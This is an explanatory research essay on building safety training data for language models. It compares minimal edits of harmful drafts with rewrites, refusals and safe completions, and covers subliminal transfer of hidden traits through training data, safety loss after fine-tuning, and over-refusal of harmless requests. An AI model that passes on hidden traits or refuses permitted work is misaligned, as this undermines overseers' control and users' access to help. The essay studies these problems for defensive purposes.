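None of these experiments trained a model on lightly corrected harmful drafts, so applying their findings to minimal-edit revision is an inference. A model trained on light revisions of its own ordinary answers has no new trait to pick up from the unchanged words, but the worry is that it will keep the traits it already has.

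The inference is stronger if the drafts come from a model in a different state from the model being trained. A developer might use a system prompt to provoke harmful drafts, revise them lightly, and then train the model without that prompt. This closely resembles the experiments above, with harmfulness in place of a love of owls. Constitutional AI has a similar structure, because a model without harmlessness training wrote the drafts and a fresh model learned from the revisions. In both cases, the words left unchanged might carry some of the drafting model's disposition even if they look harmless.

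A full rewrite would replace the drafter's words with the reviser's, which helps only if the reviser lacks the trait. In the study by Gisler and colleagues, the teachers reworded every sentence, and the wording carried their preferences. A rewrite by the same model under the same harmful prompt could therefore be as bad as a light edit.

Preference pairs can transmit traits too. Feng and colleagues studied a method that picks pairs from an existing dataset according to the score

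$$w=\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $s$ is a system prompt such as "You really love owls". The score is high if the prompt favours the better answer over the worse one. DPO on high-scoring pairs gave the student a liking for owls, although nobody had written the answers for that purpose. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the transfer stronger.

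The prompt would usually affect a draft and its one-word edit about equally, so $w$ should be close to zero. Training on minimal pairs with DPO may therefore pass on less of the drafter's hidden traits than training on the revisions alone with SFT. The cancellation that lets a prejudice go unpenalised would also keep other traits from being reinforced.

Developers who revise and retrain in several rounds can't count on an unwanted trait to disappear by itself. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains of student models, each learning from the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly in later ones but persisted.

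### Changing what the kept words teach

One remedy is to give the changed words more weight. If five words in 100 are new, counting each five times, as in *RLHF-V*, raises their share of the total weight from 5% to 21%. Each would need a weight of 19 for the new words to match the kept words. A developer can also give the kept words no weight, which is an option in Guo and colleagues' loss. SFT would then stop reinforcing the framing directly, but nothing would teach the model to avoid it.

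Masking can prevent subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues that eliminated the effect by masking the tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions. Those tokens aren't necessarily the ones a reviser changed, so a developer who masks only the obviously harmful words could miss them.

Making several revisions of each draft addresses the problem that Joshi and He identified. When they kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more kinds of edit, accuracy on unfamiliar text rose. For the Norlander draft, one revision could remove the insult, another could dispute the idea of inborn criminality, and a third could dispute the premise. The first two would still contain harm, so they would be poor SFT targets. But the first could serve as the worse answer in a preference pair, with the third as the better one. Neither contains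 the insult, so the model could no longer lower the loss just by avoiding "rats".

Mixing in full rewrites can make a model accept a premise less often, but a few rewrites among many light edits would not be enough. In the example of the model that accepts the premise 60% of the time, suppose some of the selected drafts get a full rewrite that disputes the premise and the rest get light edits that keep it. A model that fitted this mixture perfectly would accept the premise less often than before only if rewrites made up more than 40% of the targets.

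Some evidence from classifiers favors larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a method for reversing a review's verdict with looser, more extensive changes. In some settings, classifiers trained on the rewritten reviews did better than those trained on people's minimal edits.

All these remedies work best if the developer knows what the kept words might be teaching. Egan and colleagues offer a way to look for an unknown trait. One teacher produces datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. What a copy learns about its task varies from one dataset to the next, while the teacher's trait should change every copy in much the same way. The method estimates the direction of that shared change as

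$$\hat u\;\propto\;S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the parameters and $S$ measures how much the changes differ between datasets. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree. The developer can exaggerate $\hat u$ in a model to see which trait appears in its answers, then remove that direction.

The method worked for animal preferences, with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. It assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, as a love of owls is to continuing number sequences. But a prejudice about Norlanders affects how a model answers questions about them, so if the tasks include those questions, the method may not be able to separate the prejudice from the tasks.

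## When is a rewrite or a refusal the better target?

A developer who doesn't trust the words that a minimal edit keeps from a harmful draft can discard the draft and train the model on another kind of answer. A standard refusal is a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that". An explained refusal gives a reason and redirects the user to something harmless. A safe completion provides as much of the requested help as the developer's safety policy allows. A full rewrite starts the answer again and may dispute the question, correct the facts or simply answer well.

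Stock refusals, explained refusals and safe completions usually share little wording with the draft, so edit distance hardly distinguishes them, but their effects in training differ a good deal. Recent experiments favour explained refusals and safe completions over stock refusals, though they don't include minimal edits.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this fails when the wording of a request hides its purpose. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the technical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same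 information. Such requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful applications.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the safety of the answer. In the first stage, a model reads the relevant safety policy before responding. It answers in full if the request is harmless, gives only general guidance if the subject is restricted, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and some alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers rather than revising them, and the rest become targets for supervised fine-tuning.

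The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite breach of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the refusal with alternatives. The formula resembles the joint score for detoxification, but uses helpfulness to the user instead of similarity to the original. It doesn't set a hard limit on harm, because an answer with a minor breach, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would earn more than the fully safe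 refusal with alternatives.

OpenAI also changed its policy on what counts as unsafe. An answer to an illicit request now counts as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not step-by-step instructions. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should decline to give even general information the policy would otherwise allow.

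### Safer answers and milder failures

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training, and also o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded the answers.

| Type of request | Safety, experimental models | Helpfulness of safe answers, experimental models | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
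|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Over 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests doesn't mean that the model helped with them. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that only offers safety advice scores 2, so adding advice to every refusal would raise the score by a whole point.

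Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe. A smaller share of the unsafe answers to malicious requests carried a high risk of harm. For benign and dual-use requests, the harm in unsafe answers mostly dropped from moderate to low or negligible. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The experimental models were about equally safe on those prompts, so other improvements may explain some of the difference between the two released models.

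Human reviewers reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the experimental models, they rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower after safe-completion training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

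Later documents show OpenAI extending the approach. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results on difficult prompts as the share of answers that were "not unsafe". By September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had replaced this with a "safe completion rate" that covers a model's actions as well as its words. The new measure still only checks that nothing breaks the policy, so a stock refusal would pass. OpenAI also measured helpfulness on legitimate requests, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. The results don't show how much of this came from safe-completion training.

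Plain refusal remains the aim for some requests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening with its separate biology filters switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. A refusal can also include an explanation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's refusal but steers the wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

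### Which safety lessons survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a safe model for new tasks, and this can undo its safety training even if the new data are harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, from November 2026, tests whether the kind of training target affects how much safety the model retains.

A stock refusal may be easy to learn and easy to lose because it has so little to do with the request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". The base model Llama-3-8B, which has no instruction or safety training, learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly in roughly 100 training steps, about as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The refusal also produced gradients at the model's output layer about eight times as large as those from an explanatory answer written for the particular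 request.

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful requests were paired with one of three kinds of target: stock refusals, the usual answers from the model's instruction-trained version, or explanatory answers. To get the explanatory answers, they told the instruction-trained version to analyse how and why the request was harmful and then respond appropriately. They first weakened the refusal habit in two of these instruction-trained versions, partly by training them briefly on 100 harmful examples.

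They then fine-tuned each model on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions from the AdvBench set that produced a harmful answer before and after this last stage.

| Base model | Stock refusals | Usual answers | Explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
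| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Training on explanatory answers gave the lowest harmful-answer rate at both stages for every model, but more than half of the requests still produced harmful answers by the end. Part of the final advantage came from starting at a lower rate. Qwen's rate rose by 30 points after training on explanatory answers and by 26 after training on stock refusals, so the benefit of explanatory answers didn't fade more slowly for that model. Llama's rate rose by 26 points after explanatory answers and by 38 after stock refusals.

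A second test on Llama used mathematics problems for the further training. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals as targets, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanatory answers. The model refused only slightly more harmless but sensitive prompts after training on explanatory answers (9.6%) than after training on stock refusals (9.2%).

The advantage was smaller with DPO. Training on pairs chosen for natural, helpful and safe answers made the final harmful rate only 2 to 4 points lower than training on an existing set of safe and unsafe pairs.

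Explaining why something is dangerous can reveal how to do it. By the main measure, Llama gave usable harmful details in 20.8% of its answers after training on explanations and 23.5% after training on stock refusals. But it gave highly specific details more often after training on explanations (5.2%) than on stock refusals (4.0%). The researchers had checked only samples of the explanatory targets for safety, so some of this detail may have come from the targets.

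The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the answer's length or its closeness to the model's usual style. A minimal edit could be just as close to that style without explaining anything, so a direct test against edited drafts would be useful.

### The missing comparison

A brief search found no direct comparison of edited drafts with fresh safe answers as safety training data. The closest result is in *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), where models wrote their own safety prompts and answers, which were then mixed into later fine-tuning to preserve safety. A guard model identified the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10% of the total. Training on revised versions of these answers made the model safer than leaving them out.

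Fang and colleagues explain that the prompts behind unsafe answers are the difficult ones, where the model has most to learn. That supports revising bad drafts but doesn't favour small revisions. Leaving out an answer also left out its prompt, so the benefit of revising may have come from keeping the prompt, and a fresh answer might have worked as well. Fresh answers can teach safety. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) reports that training a Japanese model on reference answers to risky questions reduced its violations without making it less useful on a general test.

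A proper comparison would start with a few thousand harmful drafts from one model. Some would have a single bad word, and others a false claim, a false premise or a harmful purpose. The same reviser would write several targets for every prompt:

- the smallest edit that seems adequate
- a looser edit
- a full rewrite made with the draft in view
- a fresh answer written without seeing the draft
- a stock refusal, as a baseline.

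The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each kind of target, using the same prompts and the same number of examples. They would do this with both SFT and preference pairs, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

Raters who didn't know how each text was made would judge the harm in the targets and in the trained models' answers. The results for all prompts would show what a developer gets in practice, including the effect of any harm that small edits leave behind. The researchers could then repeat the training using only prompts for which every target was safe. If minimal edits did worse with all prompts but not with this safer set, the remaining harm would be the likely cause. If they did worse with both, keeping the draft's words would itself seem to make the results worse. The safer set would contain mostly drafts with simple faults, so the researchers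 should compare the methods separately for each kind of fault.

The training data should also leave out some kinds of harm, such as bad medical advice, and the final test should include them. Joshi and He's classifiers often got worse at kinds of edit they hadn't seen, and a model trained to remove insults might likewise learn nothing about removing dangerous recommendations. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch a model that has become safe by refusing everything, and it should be repeated after further ordinary fine-tuning.

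The judging would take a lot of work. Researchers would need about 1,800 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful rates of 10% and 13% at the usual 5% significance level. With five kinds of target and three judges per answer, one training method would require about 27,000 judgements, before any repeats.

### Replacing the smallest harmful unit

The evidence points to a provisional rule, though nobody has tested it as a way to make training data. The reviser should find the smallest part of the draft that makes it harmful, which may be a word, a claim, a premise or the purpose of the whole answer, and replace all of it. Closeness to the draft should matter only when choosing among revisions already judged safe.

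To find how much of the draft needs to change, the reviser can start with the smallest part that might be at fault and imagine the draft without it. If the rest would still do harm, the reviser considers a larger part. Identifying the fault first guards against settling for the version closest to the draft that a classifier happens to accept.

Suppose a user asks when Norlanders first settled on the coast, and the draft is "The first Norlander rats reached the coast in 1820". If the date is right, changing "rats" to "settlers" is enough to fix the answer. A full rewrite could introduce a wrong date, and a refusal would withhold a correct answer. If the user had written the sentence and asked for a polish, the need to preserve their meaning would be another reason to change only the slur. The edited answer is also a suitable target for either SFT or DPO, because everything it keeps is worth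 learning. A developer using DPO should still add an SFT term, since the paired answers are nearly identical.

The answer "Those Norlander rats steal because it is in their nature" needs a rewrite that denies its premise, because any smaller edit would still imply that Norlanders steal more than other people. A stock refusal would avoid repeating the stereotype but leave the user believing it, much like the evasive answers that Constitutional AI tried to prevent. In a longer answer, the reviser could keep any paragraphs that don't depend on the premise but would have to replace every conclusion that does.

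Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords, and the model writes a polite, convincing one. None of its words are offensive, and deleting any one sentence would probably leave an email that still works, because the harm is in its purpose. Its clarity and friendly tone are part of what makes it dangerous. The whole draft should be replaced, ideally with a refusal that explains why and perhaps offers advice on recognising such emails.

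Dual-use requests fall between these cases. The harmful part of o3's answer about fireworks was the working specifications. GPT-5 withheld those and referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment. Under the rule, this safe completion would be a better target than a refusal unless the user had stated a harmful intention.

### Objections to the rule

The obvious difficulty is locating the harm. Even trained workers picked the word that a Wikipedia editor had changed in only about half of biased sentences, and a premise is harder to point to than a word. The two possible mistakes also have different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm extends beyond the smaller unit, $H$ the cost of leaving it in, and $L$ the cost of losing sound text by replacing the larger unit. Replacing the larger unit is the better choice when

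$$pH>L$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the rule is to replace more text whenever the leftover harm would be more than ten times as bad as losing that text. For instructions about weapons or medicines, a reviser with any real doubt would nearly always replace more. The rule would then amount to a full rewrite in the cases that matter most, and searching for a smaller unit would be wasted effort.

Some harms don't fit the list of units. An omission has no words to replace, so the reviser has to add something. In the answer about the two-month cough, the unit is the whole advice, and a reviser would recognise this only by knowing that the symptoms need a doctor.

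Another objection is that the rule gives up the clear training signal that small edits provide. In Deshmukh and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model learned about twice as much from minimal corrections as from larger ones. But all of those corrections were right, so the result supports small edits only after the safety check, and the rule already allows them there.

Checking revisions takes more work than writing them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) starts with a set of medical answers, only 28% of which received relatively safe scores. GPT-5.6 Sol revised 45,000 of them automatically, and clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the revisions. Under the rule, reviewers couldn't save time by checking only the changed words.

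Sampling many answers and keeping a safe one can't always replace revision, because often none of the answers is safe. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the Alpaca model generated 50 answers to each of 10,813 prompts, and for 34% of the prompts none was safe enough to use. For two other models the figure was about 11%. If a draft answer to such a prompt has no sound part to keep, the reviser may do better to start again.
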